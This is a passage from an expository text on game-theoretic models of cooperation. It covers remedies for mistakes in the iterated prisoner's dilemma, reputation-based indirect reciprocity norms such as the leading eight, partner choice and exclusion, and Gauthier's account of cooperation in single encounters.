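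In *The logic of contrition*, Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) found that contrite tit for tat is as good as tit for tat at invading a population of defectors and much better at recovering from mistakes of action when both players use it. But it is vulnerable to mistakes of perception. Suppose Ruth helps and Tom wrongly believes that she didn't. He withholds his help, thinking the punishment is fair, but she sees an unprovoked defection and punishes him in turn. They end up taking turns defecting, like two ordinary tit-for-tat players.

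Contrition also repairs only one's own mistakes. If Ruth is contrite and Tom plays ordinary tit for tat, she can restore cooperation after her own mistake, but after his they keep retaliating against each other. This helps explain a result in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, which compared the remedies in tournaments and simulations. Generosity was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise, but contrition was even better at restoring cooperation quickly when they had.

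### Win-stay, lose-shift

A player of win-stay, lose-shift repeats her last move if it earned her 5 or 3 points and changes it if it earned her 1 or 0. She therefore cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects if they made different ones. Ruth's mistaken defection earns her 5 points, so she defects again, while Tom gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1 point and switch back to cooperation.

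This costs them more than contrition does, but neither has to remember who was at fault.

| Both players use | After one mistaken defection | Points the pair loses in total |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | They take turns defecting | 1 a round until another mistake |
| Generous tit for tat (1/3) | Two retaliations on average | About 3 |
| Contrite tit for tat | One accepted punishment | 2 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | One round of mutual defection | 5 |
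| Grim trigger | Both defect for ever | 1 at first, then 4 a round |

Win-stay, lose-shift does badly against someone who always defects. Its player cooperates and gets 0, switches to defection and gets 1, and, still dissatisfied, tries cooperating again. She averages half a point a round. The defector averages 3, the same as he would get from steady mutual cooperation, so in a very long game he has nothing to gain by switching to cooperation.

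With these payoffs, the strategy is not even a best reply to itself in a game that may end. A player who defects once gains 2 points now and loses 2 points in the following round of mutual defection. Because that round may never take place, her expected loss is smaller than her gain, so she defects.

### Which remedies spread

Nowak and Sigmund's 1992 simulations, in which a few reciprocators outlasted the exploiters, also tested generosity. Each strategy consisted of two probabilities, one of cooperating after the other player cooperated and one of cooperating after the other player defected. Neither could be exactly 0 or 1, so every player made mistakes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, once a strategy close to generous tit for tat had replaced the reciprocators, evolution stopped. If players of some other strategy replaced 1% of the population, the newcomers would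 die out.

They changed their minds a year later in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993), which let players respond to their own last move as well as the other player's. All players began by moving at random, and a few players with a new strategy arrived every 100 generations. After ten million generations, 90% of the runs had reached steady cooperation. Strategies close to win-stay, lose-shift dominated 91.7% of those runs, and tit for tat and its generous version together dominated at most the other 8.3%.

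Win-stay, lose-shift may succeed because of how it treats unconditional cooperators. When a player using it defects on one by mistake, she gets 5 points and keeps defecting. Unconditional cooperators therefore do worse than everyone else, which prevents them from spreading by drift and letting defectors in, as they can in a village of tit-for-tat players.

Mistakes can also limit drift by revealing who would retaliate and who wouldn't, which can break the tie between their scores. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012) cites Robert Boyd's 1989 finding that cooperative strategies can be evolutionarily stable in a noisy game, although uncooperative ones can be too.

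In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied simulated players who learn from their own results instead of copying others. The players usually choose whichever move has served them best, but sometimes try a move at random, which has the same effect as a mistake. A player who cooperates gives up an amount *c* so that the other gains a larger amount *b*. The study's discount factor measures how much players value the next round and plays the same part as *w*. The researchers found that grim trigger is stable when this factor is above *c*/*b*, and that win-stay, lose-shift is stable when it is above *c*/(*b* − *c*).

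If a player gives up 2 points to cooperate and the other player gains 8, grim trigger needs a discount factor above 1/4, and win-stay, lose-shift needs one above 1/3. If the other player gains only 3, grim trigger needs a factor above 2/3, and win-stay, lose-shift is never stable. But grim trigger's lower threshold is misleading, because the strategy becomes unstable again when players care a great deal about the future and rarely experiment. Win-stay, lose-shift remains stable under those conditions, and the simulated players learned it reliably.

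Tit for tat was not stable, however much the future mattered. A learner facing a tit-for-tat player does better by always cooperating if the future matters enough, because that ends any feud, and by always defecting if it doesn't. When the players learned which strategy to use instead of which move to make, they went from constant defection through tit for tat to generous tit for tat. They then cycled among several strategies but nearly always cooperated.

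No remedy for mistakes works best in all conditions. In a tournament where chance altered 10% of moves, tit for tat came sixth of 21. Tit for two tats ranked above it, as did two programs that estimated how their opponents responded to them. Forgiveness also helps less as mistakes become more common. If half of all moves were mistakes, players' moves would not depend on how others had treated them, so the best reply would be to defect.

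### How people respond to mistakes

Fudenberg and colleagues had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in a Harvard laboratory. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8. In the main sessions, a computer reversed one move in eight at random. Players knew this and knew when it had reversed their own move, but they couldn't tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate. Cooperating cost 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session.

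When the benefit was 3, no cooperative strategy could be an equilibrium, and players cooperated 32% of the time in the last four games of the session. With larger benefits, they cooperated between 49% and 61% of the time. In these sessions, 63% to 67% of players kept cooperating after a partner's first defection. Many said afterwards that they had given their partners the benefit of the doubt and defected only after two or three defections.

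Mistakes seem to have made players more patient. When the benefit was 8, 42% of players overlooked a first defection if there were no mistakes, compared with 77% when the computer reversed one move in sixteen and 66% when it reversed one in eight. Players could cope with a moderate number of mistakes. Total cooperation was 78% with no mistakes and 82% at one in sixteen, but dropped to 59% at one in eight.

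Patience earned more points when cooperation was valuable. Given how everyone else played, tit for two tats would have earned about 30 points a game when the benefit was 8, while always defecting would have earned 21. When the benefit was only 3, always defecting earned the most. Fudenberg and colleagues also found that people who gave more money away in a separate task were no more likely to overlook a defection, which suggests the players were patient more for strategic reasons than out of kindness. They found no sign that anyone used win-stay, lose-shift, despite its success in simulations.

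FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one repeat of the experiment in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, a successful one from 2016.

### When players can see what others intended

In *It's the thought that counts* (2015), Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber asked whether people would ignore accidents if they could recognise them. They kept the continuation probability of 7/8 and the error rate of 1/8 from their earlier experiment, but showed each player both the move the partner had chosen and the move the computer carried out. They compared these games with games in which intentions were hidden or no moves were reversed. A total of 338 people took part, some of them in sessions from the earlier experiment.

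| Benefit to partner (cost 2) | Mistakes, intentions hidden | Mistakes, intentions visible | No mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 32% cooperation | 60% | 49% |
| 8 points | 59% | 75% | 78% |

Seeing a partner's intentions was enough to undo the damage from noise. When a partner's intended choice differed from the move actually played, players' next moves matched the intended choice 82% of the time.

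A self-interested player in a repeated game also has reason to judge a partner by his intentions. The threat of punishment can change what the partner chooses, but not whether the computer alters that choice, so punishing accidents loses cooperation without deterring anyone. In a one-shot game, a player who wants only money has no reason to consider intentions. People still consider them, though they give more weight to outcomes than in repeated games. Rand and colleagues suggest that people carry over a habit that serves them well in lasting relationships.

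A minority of players took outcomes into account. When the benefit of cooperation was 3, about 15% of players counted a partner as cooperative only if he had both meant to cooperate and done so. Some of them may have disliked falling behind, or feared that a partner who had defected by accident would expect retaliation and defect. When the benefit was 8, about 19% forgave a partner who had tried to defect but had cooperated by accident.

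Visible intentions also made people's strategies simpler. With a benefit of 8, 81% of the cooperative strategies looked back no further than the previous round when intentions were visible, compared with 43% when they were hidden. Players who could not see intentions apparently looked further back to work them out, which suggests that a record of conduct is partly a substitute for knowing what people meant to do.

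Intention in this experiment is much narrower than motive. A player could see that her partner had chosen to defect, but not whether he had done so from greed, fear or malice. Players cooperated well without knowing this. A society can therefore excuse accidents without bringing back the test for malice. It needs to find out whether someone tried to cooperate, which is usually easier than finding out whether he bears anyone ill will.

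### Explanations and apologies

Outside the laboratory, no computer reveals what people chose. People can say they meant to cooperate, but so can a deliberate defector. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) let players in a noisy game tell each other which move they intended. Most messages were honest, though most players lied at least occasionally. The messages increased cooperation when it was highly rewarding and reduced it when it was not. The researchers concluded that talk helps only when people already have a selfish reason to cooperate.

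An apology is more convincing if the person making it loses something by doing so. *When it's Good to Feel Bad* (Rosenstock and O'Connor, 2018) models players who can apologise after a mistake in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, along with cheats who apologise and go on defecting. In the model, guilt either makes an apology more believable or means that apologising lowers the player's own payoff.

To deter a cheat, an apology must take more than 2 points from him, because he gains 2 each time he defects on a cooperator and gets away with it. If every apology took 3 points, cheating and then apologising would leave him worse off, while an honest person who made one mistake in a hundred moves would lose an average of only 0.03 points a round. Contrite tit for tat also takes 3 points from the offender, who cooperates for a round while the victim does not, and gets 0 instead of 3. A farmer who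 misses her neighbour's harvest and then works a day for him without asking for help in return has given better evidence than any explanation. Her neighbour can see the work, so he is still judging her by her conduct.

### What a record of defections proves

A person's conduct is evidence of whether they are trustworthy, and an invented example can illustrate how strong that evidence is. Suppose a village has 90 honest cooperators, who fail to help by mistake in 10% of encounters, and ten exploiters, who fail to help in 60% of encounters and help in the rest to keep up appearances. Nobody can tell the two groups apart at first, and each person's failures are independent of one another.

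After one encounter with each villager, a newcomer can expect nine honest people and six exploiters to have defected. Someone who defects in the first encounter therefore has a 40% chance of being an exploiter and is still more likely to be honest. Under Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, a second defection in a row raises the chance that he is an exploiter to 80%, and a third raises it to 96%.

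A single defection is even weaker evidence against someone who otherwise cooperates. The next table covers five encounters with each villager. Its last two columns show what would happen if the village guarded against everyone with at least the number of defections in that row.

| Defections in five encounters | Chance that this person is an exploiter | Honest people guarded against (of 90) | Exploiters guarded against (of 10) |
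|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 37 | 10 |
| 2 | 26% | 7 | 9 |
| 3 | 83% | 1 | 7 |
| 4 | 98% | 0 | 3 |

A complete stranger has a 10% chance of being an exploiter. Someone who has defected once in five encounters is less likely to be one, because the four times they helped count for more than the one time they didn't.

The numbers depend on the assumptions. If honest people failed only 1% of the time, someone who defected in a single encounter would have an 87% probability of being an exploiter. Honest failures also often come in runs, as when a farmer is ill for a whole season. Her neighbours learn little more from several absences with the same cause than from one. But if she is ill every season, they can't rely on her help, however sincerely she intends to give it, so they have reason to make other arrangements without thinking badly of her.

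### The benefit of the doubt and its price

People who mean well deserve some forgiveness, because almost all of them will eventually need it. With a 10% error rate, 41% of honest villagers fail someone at least once in five encounters, and 88% do in twenty. People who support a rule that tolerates occasional failures are therefore also protecting themselves.

In a lasting relationship, a player risks little by being patient. Suppose Tom defects on Ruth in their first encounter, and she must either give him another chance and then play tit for tat, or defect from then on. If an honest Tom would play tit for tat without further mistakes, she faces the same choice as with a new partner who either plays tit for tat or always defects. With a *w* of 0.9, she should give him the chance if she thinks the probability that he is honest is at least about 6%, and the villagers' figure for that probability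 after one defection is 60%.

Forgiveness is riskier when another betrayal would be a disaster. If another betrayal would leave Ruth with a loss of 30 points instead of a score of 0, she should give Tom another chance only if the probability that he is honest is at least 66%. Based on the same record, she could therefore reasonably lend him a ladder but refuse to lend him the money for a farm.

Ruth's calculation also assumes that Tom's behaviour is fixed, but people adapt to how others forgive. Fudenberg and colleagues report that some players planned to cooperate at first and then defect, hoping their partners would blame the computer. A predictable rule makes this easy. Someone who knows that Ruth plays tit for two tats can defect every other round and average 4 points, while she averages 1.5. When the benefit in the experiment was 5 or 8, defecting in the first round and then playing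 tit for two tats would have narrowly outscored the best strategy people used, though hardly anyone tried it.

Generous tit for tat avoids this by forgiving at random, and no more often than the formula allows, so nobody gains by counting on forgiveness. A village could hardly draw lots to decide whom to excuse, but it could get much the same protection by looking at each person's whole record and expecting people to make up for the harm they cause. The record of someone who defects every other season would soon show a pattern, even if he never defects twice in a row.

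Giving someone the benefit of the doubt also doesn't require taking the same risk again. Ruth can accept that Tom's absence was an accident and still ask him to help with her harvest next year before she helps with his. If he does, she has lost nothing by believing him. But she can't learn much about him quickly, because she sees him at only one harvest a year. After five harvests, he may have let her down three times. Five neighbours who compared notes could know as much after a single autumn, provided they reported his actions accurately.

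## Reputation: how a society labels its members

Five neighbours who tell each other about their dealings with a man can judge him by how he has treated all of them. Game theorists call this indirect reciprocity. In direct reciprocity, such as tit for tat, a player responds only to how others have treated her. In the usual models of indirect reciprocity, a society labels each member good or bad, and people use the labels to decide whom to help. These models are the most literal version of the proposal to judge people by cooperation, because they must specify exactly which actions earn a good label.

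### The donation game

Most of these models use the donation game. One player, the donor, can accept a cost *c* to give another player, the recipient, a larger benefit *b*. If she refuses, neither player's payoff changes. They are unlikely to meet again, so the recipient can't repay her or retaliate.

Two donation games played at once in opposite directions make a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a player who helps loses *c* = 1 point and the player helped gains *b* = 3. If both players help, each gains 2 points, and if neither does, both get nothing. A player who takes help without giving any gains 3, and one who gives help without getting any loses 1. Adding 1 to every payoff gives 4, 3, 1 and 0, which are the usual payoffs except that the temptation is 4 instead of 5. The examples of labelling below use these values of *c* and *b*.

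In a single donation game, the donor always does better by refusing. She has a reason to help only if other people hear about it and treat her accordingly. The biologist Richard Alexander coined the term "indirect reciprocity" for this and thought that moral systems were examples of it.

### Image scoring

The simplest labelling rule depends only on whether someone helps. In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, Nowak and Sigmund (1998) gave each player an image score that rose by one point when the player helped and fell by one when the player refused. Each player had a threshold and helped anyone whose score reached it, and thresholds that earned higher payoffs became more common. In a simulation of 100 players who had an average of 2.5 encounters each per generation, everyone ended up with a threshold of zero, so they helped newcomers,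 who started at zero, and anyone who had helped at least as often as refused.

A simpler version of the model shows how much people need to know about each other. Suppose that a person's label depends only on her last decision as a donor, and that everyone helps people with good labels and refuses people with bad ones. A villager knows any given person's label with probability *q*, and otherwise gives him the benefit of the doubt. In the long run, someone who always helps pays *c* whenever she is the donor and receives *b* whenever she is the recipient. Someone who always refuses pays nothing, but only people who don't know his label will help him, so he receives an average of *b*(1 − *q*). If people are donors as often as recipients, helping pays when *b* − *c* is greater than *b*(1 − *q*), or

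*q* > *c*/*b*.

If helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the recipient 3, villagers must know more than a third of each other's labels for helping to be stable. If they know half, a helper gains 2 points over one turn giving help and one turn needing it, while a refuser gains 1.5. People with few encounters ahead of them need to know more labels, because a refuser may never face the consequences. Each villager must expect more than five encounters if they know half the labels, but only slightly more than two if they know all of them.

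This favours small communities. When about ten onlookers saw each encounter, cooperative strategies made up 90% of a population of 20, 47% of a population of 50 and only 18% of a population of 100. Populations also cycled. Unconditional cooperators gradually replaced people who looked at scores, and then defectors spread, as happened in the tit-for-tat village.

Reputation may also give people a reason to help only as much as they need to. In another version of the model, players could also consider their own scores. When everyone knew every score, the most common strategy was to help only while one's own score was below 1, and players helped in 55% of encounters. When only onlookers knew what a player had done, players did better by building up a higher score, because many good deeds went unseen.

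### The cost of refusing a cheat

Image scoring has a serious flaw, which Nowak and Sigmund acknowledged. Someone who refuses to help a defector lowers her own score as much as if she had refused to help an honest neighbour.

Suppose everyone knows all the labels. A villager keeps her label until she is next a donor, when her decision earns her a new one. She is equally likely to be a donor or a recipient in each encounter, so on average she will be a recipient once before then. A recipient gets 3 points if her label is good and nothing if it is bad, so a good label is worth 3 points on average.

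If she refuses to help a known cheat, she keeps 1 point but loses a good label worth 3, so she does better by helping him. Everyone else can work this out too. Cheats therefore get as much help as honest people, and nobody has a reason to be honest. People will help the good only if a good label is worth more than *c*, the points a helper gives up, but they will refuse the bad only if it is worth less than *c*, and these conditions can't both hold.

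Accidents spread bad labels even if people stick to the rule. Suppose that one in ten attempts to help fails. Ruth's cart breaks down and she can't help, so she gets a bad label. Tom then refuses to help her and gets one as well, and so does whoever refuses Tom. If all the villagers start with good labels and take turns as donors, 90% still have them after one turn each, 81% after two and fewer than half after seven, and eventually nobody does.

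### Justified refusal

The remedy is to stop blaming people for refusing to help someone with a bad label. The economist Robert Sugden had proposed this in 1986 and called it "standing". As in contrite tit for tat, people lose good standing only by refusing to help someone who has it. The biologists Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein later argued that aiming for good standing usually beats image scoring.

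In the village where one attempt in ten fails, the standing rule keeps bad labels from spreading. Ruth loses her good label when her cart breaks down, but Tom can refuse her without losing his, and she gets hers back when she next helps someone with a good label. In the simplest version of the rule, she also gets it back by refusing someone with a bad label. Under that version, about 91% of villagers have good labels at any time.

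Standing requires more information than image scoring. An onlooker who sees Tom refuse Ruth has to know whether she deserved it. That depends on what she did earlier, and perhaps on the label of the person she did it to. A conditional cooperator and a cheat can both have many refusals on record, and an onlooker can tell them apart only by the labels of the people they refused.

### The leading eight

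In *How should we define goodness?* (2004), Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched for rules that could sustain cooperation. A donor and her recipient may each be labeled good or bad, and the donor may help or refuse. Each of these eight cases can earn her a good or a bad label, so there are 2⁸, or 256, ways to assign labels. There are also 16 ways to decide whether to help, because she can help or refuse in each of the four pairings of her label with the recipient's. Ohtsuki and Iwasa checked all 4,096 combinations and found that only eight ways of assigning labels could keep cooperation both high and stable. Theorists now call these the leading eight.

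| Donor | Recipient | What the donor should do | Her label if she helps | Her label if she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Help | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Refuse | Open | Good |
| Bad | Good | Help | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Bad | Depends on the rule | Open | Open |

Each of the three open cells can be good or bad, which gives eight rules. The rules are otherwise the same. A person earns or keeps a good label by helping good people and loses it by refusing them. A good person may refuse to help bad people without losing the label. In *The leading eight* (2006), Ohtsuki and Iwasa described successful rules as nice, retaliatory, apologetic and forgiving, much as Axelrod had described tit for tat.

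The cells on which all eight rules agree come close to the proposal's definition of a trustworthy person. The open cells, where the rules differ, include the question of how to treat a kind person who helps known cheats, which tit for tat could not solve. Four of the rules label her good and four label her bad.

Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, favoured the strictest rule, stern judging. It labels people good if they help someone good or refuse to help someone bad, and bad if they do the opposite. The rule did best in their simulations of competing groups, and they credited its success partly to its lack of ambiguity. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017), in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*, proposed a milder rule called staying, which leaves a person's label unchanged however she treats someone bad.

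A stable labelling rule is not necessarily sensible. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) discusses another sixteen rules that sustain full cooperation when mistakes are very rare and *b* is more than twice *c*. Under these rules, a person with a bad label regains a good one by refusing to help a good person, which few people would consider making amends.

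Glynatsi and colleagues also worked out how many mistakes each rule can withstand when everyone shares the same labels. Three kinds of mistake matter for stern judging. With probability *e*, a refusal looks like help. With probability *f*, an attempt to help fails, and with probability *m*, the society assigns the opposite label to the one its rule requires. Stern judging is stable if

*b*/*c* > 1/[(1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)(1 − 2*m*)].

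For cooperation to be stable, the benefit must be at least about 1.5 times the cost if each probability is 10%, and at least 2.6 times if each is 20%. The village's benefit of 3 and cost of 1 would be enough in both cases. At 25%, the benefit would have to be about 3.6 times the cost, so cooperation would no longer be stable.

### When people disagree about who is good

In these models everyone agrees on everyone's label, even when the label is wrong. In a real village, Ruth may think Tom is honest while Anna, who misheard a story about him, thinks he is a cheat. If Ruth and Anna are both stern judges and Carl helps Tom, Ruth will approve of Carl while Anna condemns him. They now disagree about two people, and will soon disagree about whoever deals with Carl.

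Under stern judging, two villagers who disagree about the recipient will also disagree about the donor, unless one of them makes another mistake. Suppose the villagers start by agreeing about everyone, but each makes an independent mistake in 5% of her judgments. After every villager has been a donor five times, any two villagers disagree about roughly a third of the others. After ten times they disagree about 44%, and in the long run they disagree about half, as they would if they judged by tossing coins.

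In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) simulated the leading eight norms under such conditions. Most failed to evolve, and the rest could not sustain full cooperation. Later work is more mixed. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023) notes a mathematical result that simple standing can be stable with private opinions, while stern judging cannot. Under simple standing, observers approve of anyone who helps and anyone who refuses to help a bad person, so disagreements about recipients spread only when someone refuses.

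A stable rule may still never become common. Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations*, used a supercomputer to simulate competition among all rules of this complexity. Swapping the labels "good" and "bad" leaves a rule unchanged, so the 4,096 combinations amount to 2,080 distinct rules. In populations of 50 where anyone could meet anyone, cooperation rarely emerged. Even in a smaller contest against only unconditional cooperators and defectors, simple standing did badly, because it rarely displaced defectors and easily drifted into unconditional cooperation.

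Cooperation evolved reliably once Murase and Hilbe divided the population into groups. The most successful rule was a little-studied member of the leading eight. Like image scoring, it approves of helping anyone and disapproves of refusing to help, but it makes an exception when a good person refuses a bad one. Two villagers who disagree about Tom will still both approve of Carl for helping him, so most everyday help does not create further disagreement.

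A society has a practical reason not to condemn people who help known cheats. Their help may make life easier for the cheats, but if a society judges people by whom they help, one wrong opinion about a recipient can ruin the reputations of everyone who helped him.

### Scores, gossip and public records

Theorists have suggested several ways to limit disagreement, such as replacing the two labels with a score so that a single mistake does not make a good person count as bad. In simulations, players scored each acquaintance from −5 to 5 and got 5% of their observations wrong. Under all eight rules, they came to regard each other as good. With two labels, this happened reliably under only two of the rules.

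But a score that changes slowly can make cooperation harder to sustain. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* shows that when reputations respond weakly to what people do, or people's help responds weakly to reputations, cooperation needs a larger benefit relative to its cost to remain stable. If refusing to help once hardly affects a villager's reputation, she has less reason to help.

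Random forgiveness, which helped tit for tat recover from mistakes, does not help much here. If Anna forgives a cheat by calling him good while her neighbours call him bad, she creates a new disagreement that spreads just as a mistake would. She would do less harm by openly agreeing that he had cheated and then helping him anyway.

Gossip can also help people agree on each other's reputations. In *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2024) calculated how much gossip a population needs before its members agree enough to sustain cooperation. They also found that biased gossip can help or hinder cooperation. The leading eight norms give people a motive for bias, because a villager who persuades others that her neighbour is a cheat can refuse to help him without losing her good label. Gossip therefore needs its own check, such as a penalty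 for people caught lying.

Another remedy is to keep a public record. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* points out that the original work on the leading eight in effect assumes a central authority that watches everyone and assigns the labels. A village court or a register of unpaid debts comes closer to this than private opinion does. Mistakes in a public record do not divide the village, because everyone shares them. But everyone will also hold a wrong entry against the person it describes, so he needs some way to correct it or to earn a better one.

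### Refusing to play

Under every rule so far, people withhold help from those labelled bad, but some societies also fine or beat them. Glynatsi and colleagues extended their model to let donors give up points to reduce a recipient's payoff. This makes a good label more valuable, since people with bad labels now lose points as well as missing out on help. But donors give up more points by punishing than by refusing, so self-interested donors will punish a cheat only if merely refusing to help would earn them a worse label. A society that relies on active punishment must therefore condemn people who only keep their distance from cheats, whereas the proposal requires only that people be allowed to do so.

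The optional prisoner's dilemma models this choice. Each player can cooperate, defect or decline to play. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if either player declines, both get a fixed payoff between P and R. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it could be 2. Defection is then no longer always the best move, because a player who expects her partner to defect does better by declining.

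The political scientist John Orbell and the psychologist Robyn Dawes saw how the option to decline a game could benefit cooperators. People often judge others by themselves, so cooperators tend to expect cooperation and are more willing to play. Suppose that 80% of people are cooperators, who agree to play nine times in ten, and the rest are defectors, who agree only two times in ten because they expect others to defect. When everyone has to play, cooperators average 2.4 points and defectors 4.2. When people can decline, cooperators average about 2.6 and defectors 2.4. Defectors lose points by declining so often, since most of the people they avoid would have cooperated with them.

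Orbell and Dawes found much the same in an experiment. People earned more on average when they could decline to play. Those who intended to cooperate did better than in the compulsory game, while those who intended to defect generally did worse, and under some conditions the cooperators earned more than the defectors. But in deciding whether to play, people seemed to rely on their own tendencies rather than on insight into their partners' character. A defector who realised that most people were cooperative would play as often as anyone and profit by it, so the option to decline protects cooperators best against defectors who expect others to defect too.

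In a repeated game, players can use experience instead. John Batali and Philip Kitcher studied a strategy called the discriminating altruist, who cooperates with anyone who has never defected on her and refuses to play with anyone who has. With a *w* of 0.9 and 2 points a round for not playing, the strategies score as follows:

| Player's strategy | Against discriminating altruist | Against always defect | Against never play |
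|---|---|---|---|
| **Discriminating altruist** | 30 | 18 | 20 |
| **Always defect** | 23 | 10 | 20 |
| **Never play** | 20 | 20 | 20 |

A lone discriminating altruist, unlike a lone tit-for-tat player, can get established in a village of defectors. She scores 18 to their 10, because she loses only the first round to each defector and then stops playing with him. People who never play score 20, so they may take over first. Discriminating altruists can then replace them, because the altruists lose nothing against people who never play and score 30 with each other.

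Batali and Kitcher found cycles of this kind, in which populations went from defection to solitude to cooperation and back. Defectors cannot break into a village of discriminating altruists directly, since 23 is less than 30, but they could return if unconditional cooperators drifted in first. Batali and Kitcher concluded that populations limited to their five strategies would be highly cooperative most of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises some caution, because their unusual methods make comparison with other studies difficult.

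Walking away deters defection less than grim trigger does, because a defector who has exploited a discriminating altruist once then gets 2 points a round instead of 1. He therefore gains by defecting unless 5 + 2*w*/(1 − *w*) is at most 3/(1 − *w*), which requires a *w* of at least 2/3, compared with 1/2 for grim trigger. If he can immediately find another victim who knows nothing about him, his former partner's refusal to play hardly matters to him, so exclusion works much better when his reputation follows him.

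### Choosing partners

In the optional game, a player who declines loses the chance to cooperate in that round, but in real life someone who distrusts one car dealer can go to another. The philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled this choice of partners in a population of people who always cooperated and people who always defected. They chose partners at random at first, but became more likely to return to those with whom they had scored well.

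Both groups soon learned to choose only cooperators. Suppose the two groups are equally large and each person chooses one partner per round. A cooperator gets 3 points from the partner she chooses. On average, one cooperator and one defector also choose her, which adds 3 points and 0 points, for a total of 6. A defector gets 5 points from the cooperator he chooses, but nobody chooses him. Cooperators come out ahead without punishing anyone, because they play three times as often.

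This result depends on how many points a cooperator loses when she is exploited. She gets 0 from a defector, which is no worse than not playing. If she lost more than 1 point each time, her total would fall below the defector's 5. Defectors can exploit her because she can choose whom to approach but cannot turn anyone away. If she could also refuse people who had cheated her, defectors would have to play each other and would get 2 points a round while she got 6.

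Letting donors choose whom to help also removes the flaw in image scoring. Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, let donors help anyone in their group or nobody. With random pairing, image scoring led to cycles of cooperation and defection, but with partner choice, cooperation was close to its maximum. A villager can help an honest neighbour instead of a cheat. Her score rises, the cheat gets nothing, and onlookers don't need to work out whether she was right to avoid him.

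The proposal is therefore easiest to follow where people have many possible partners. In a village with one miller, nobody can take their grain elsewhere, so the villagers may need rules or penalties to make him honest.

### How people use reputations

People reward those who help others, even when they know that the recipient will not repay them directly. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes an experiment by Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski with eight groups of ten Swiss students, who played under pseudonyms. In each of six rounds, every student was a donor once and a recipient once. After seeing all the recipient's earlier decisions, the donor could give up 2 francs so that the recipient got 4. Students gave more readily to those who had given to others. According to *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions*, many later experiments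 have found the same, and online buyers pay attention to sellers' reputations.

There is less evidence that people excuse justified refusals to help. Glynatsi and colleagues judge that human behaviour largely fits the principles behind the leading eight, but call the evidence on this point mixed. If many people judge a refusal without considering who was refused, a conditional cooperator may get a worse reputation than someone who helps everybody. A society that adopted the proposal would have to teach its members to consider who was refused.

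Feinberg, Willer and Schultz tested gossip and exclusion together in *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups* (2014). In their experiment, 216 people played several rounds of a game in which group members could contribute money to a shared fund, and the groups changed between rounds. When players could pass on information about former partners, they warned others about selfish ones, and contributions rose. Contributions were higher still when groups could also vote to exclude someone from a round. People who had been excluded tended to contribute more when they returned.

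Excluded members could show that they had changed because the exclusion was temporary. Under the leading eight, a person with a bad label recovers by helping someone with a good label, who must be willing to accept the help. If everyone avoids him, he cannot earn a better label, however willing he is to cooperate. A farmer who has let down several neighbours may deserve no help with his own harvest this year, but his neighbours have good reason to let him help with theirs.

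## Cooperation in a single encounter

The reasons given so far for self-interested people to cooperate all depend on a later meeting, either with the same partner or with someone who has heard how they behaved. Some encounters lead to neither. Suppose a neighbour has helped a farmer bring in her corn. His own corn will be ripe tomorrow, and she emigrates the day after. She will never need his help again, and nobody in her new country will hear whether she helped him. If everyone in her position refuses to help, a long record of cooperation shows only how people behave while they expect to need each other.

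### The dominance argument and two replies

Without a later meeting, the reasoning from the payoff table applies in full. A player who wants points should therefore defect.

The philosopher David Gauthier accepted each step of this argument but tried to avoid its conclusion. In *The Incompleat Egoist*, a 1983 Tanner Lecture on Human Values, he used the two prisoners to argue that egoism is self-defeating, because two people who do what it requires end up worse off than two people who don't.

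That doesn't yet give either prisoner a reason to keep silent. Each chooses only for himself, and if he keeps silent while the other confesses, he gets the longest sentence. To answer the dominance argument, Gauthier needed some connection between the two prisoners' choices.

Another reply changes the question each player asks. In *On David Gauthier’s Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, Sugden describes two footballers who must move at the same moment without speaking. They have a 10% chance of scoring if both go left, an 11% chance if both go right, and no chance if they split up. A player who asks only what he should do, given what the other will do, can't conclude that he should go right, even though it seems obvious, because right is best only if the other player also goes right. If he asks what the two of them should do together, the answer is to go right.

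Theorists call this team reasoning, and Sugden thinks Gauthier's theory is a version of it. Team reasoning recommends cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but a player there gains 2 points by abandoning the joint plan, whereas a footballer gains nothing by doing so. Team reasoning is therefore safe in the dilemma only with a partner who also reasons that way.

Some game theorists reject all such replies as contradictory. In their view, payoffs summarise what a player would choose, so if a player cooperates, the table must have listed her payoffs incorrectly. Sugden avoids the contradiction by defining payoffs in terms of the choices a person makes when no other player is involved. This definition leaves open how she ought to act in a game.

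### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

Gauthier's main answer, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), compares two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser always makes the move that earns her the most. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she takes to be like herself and defects against everyone else. She is a conditional cooperator who judges people by their disposition, because in a single encounter she has no past moves to go on.

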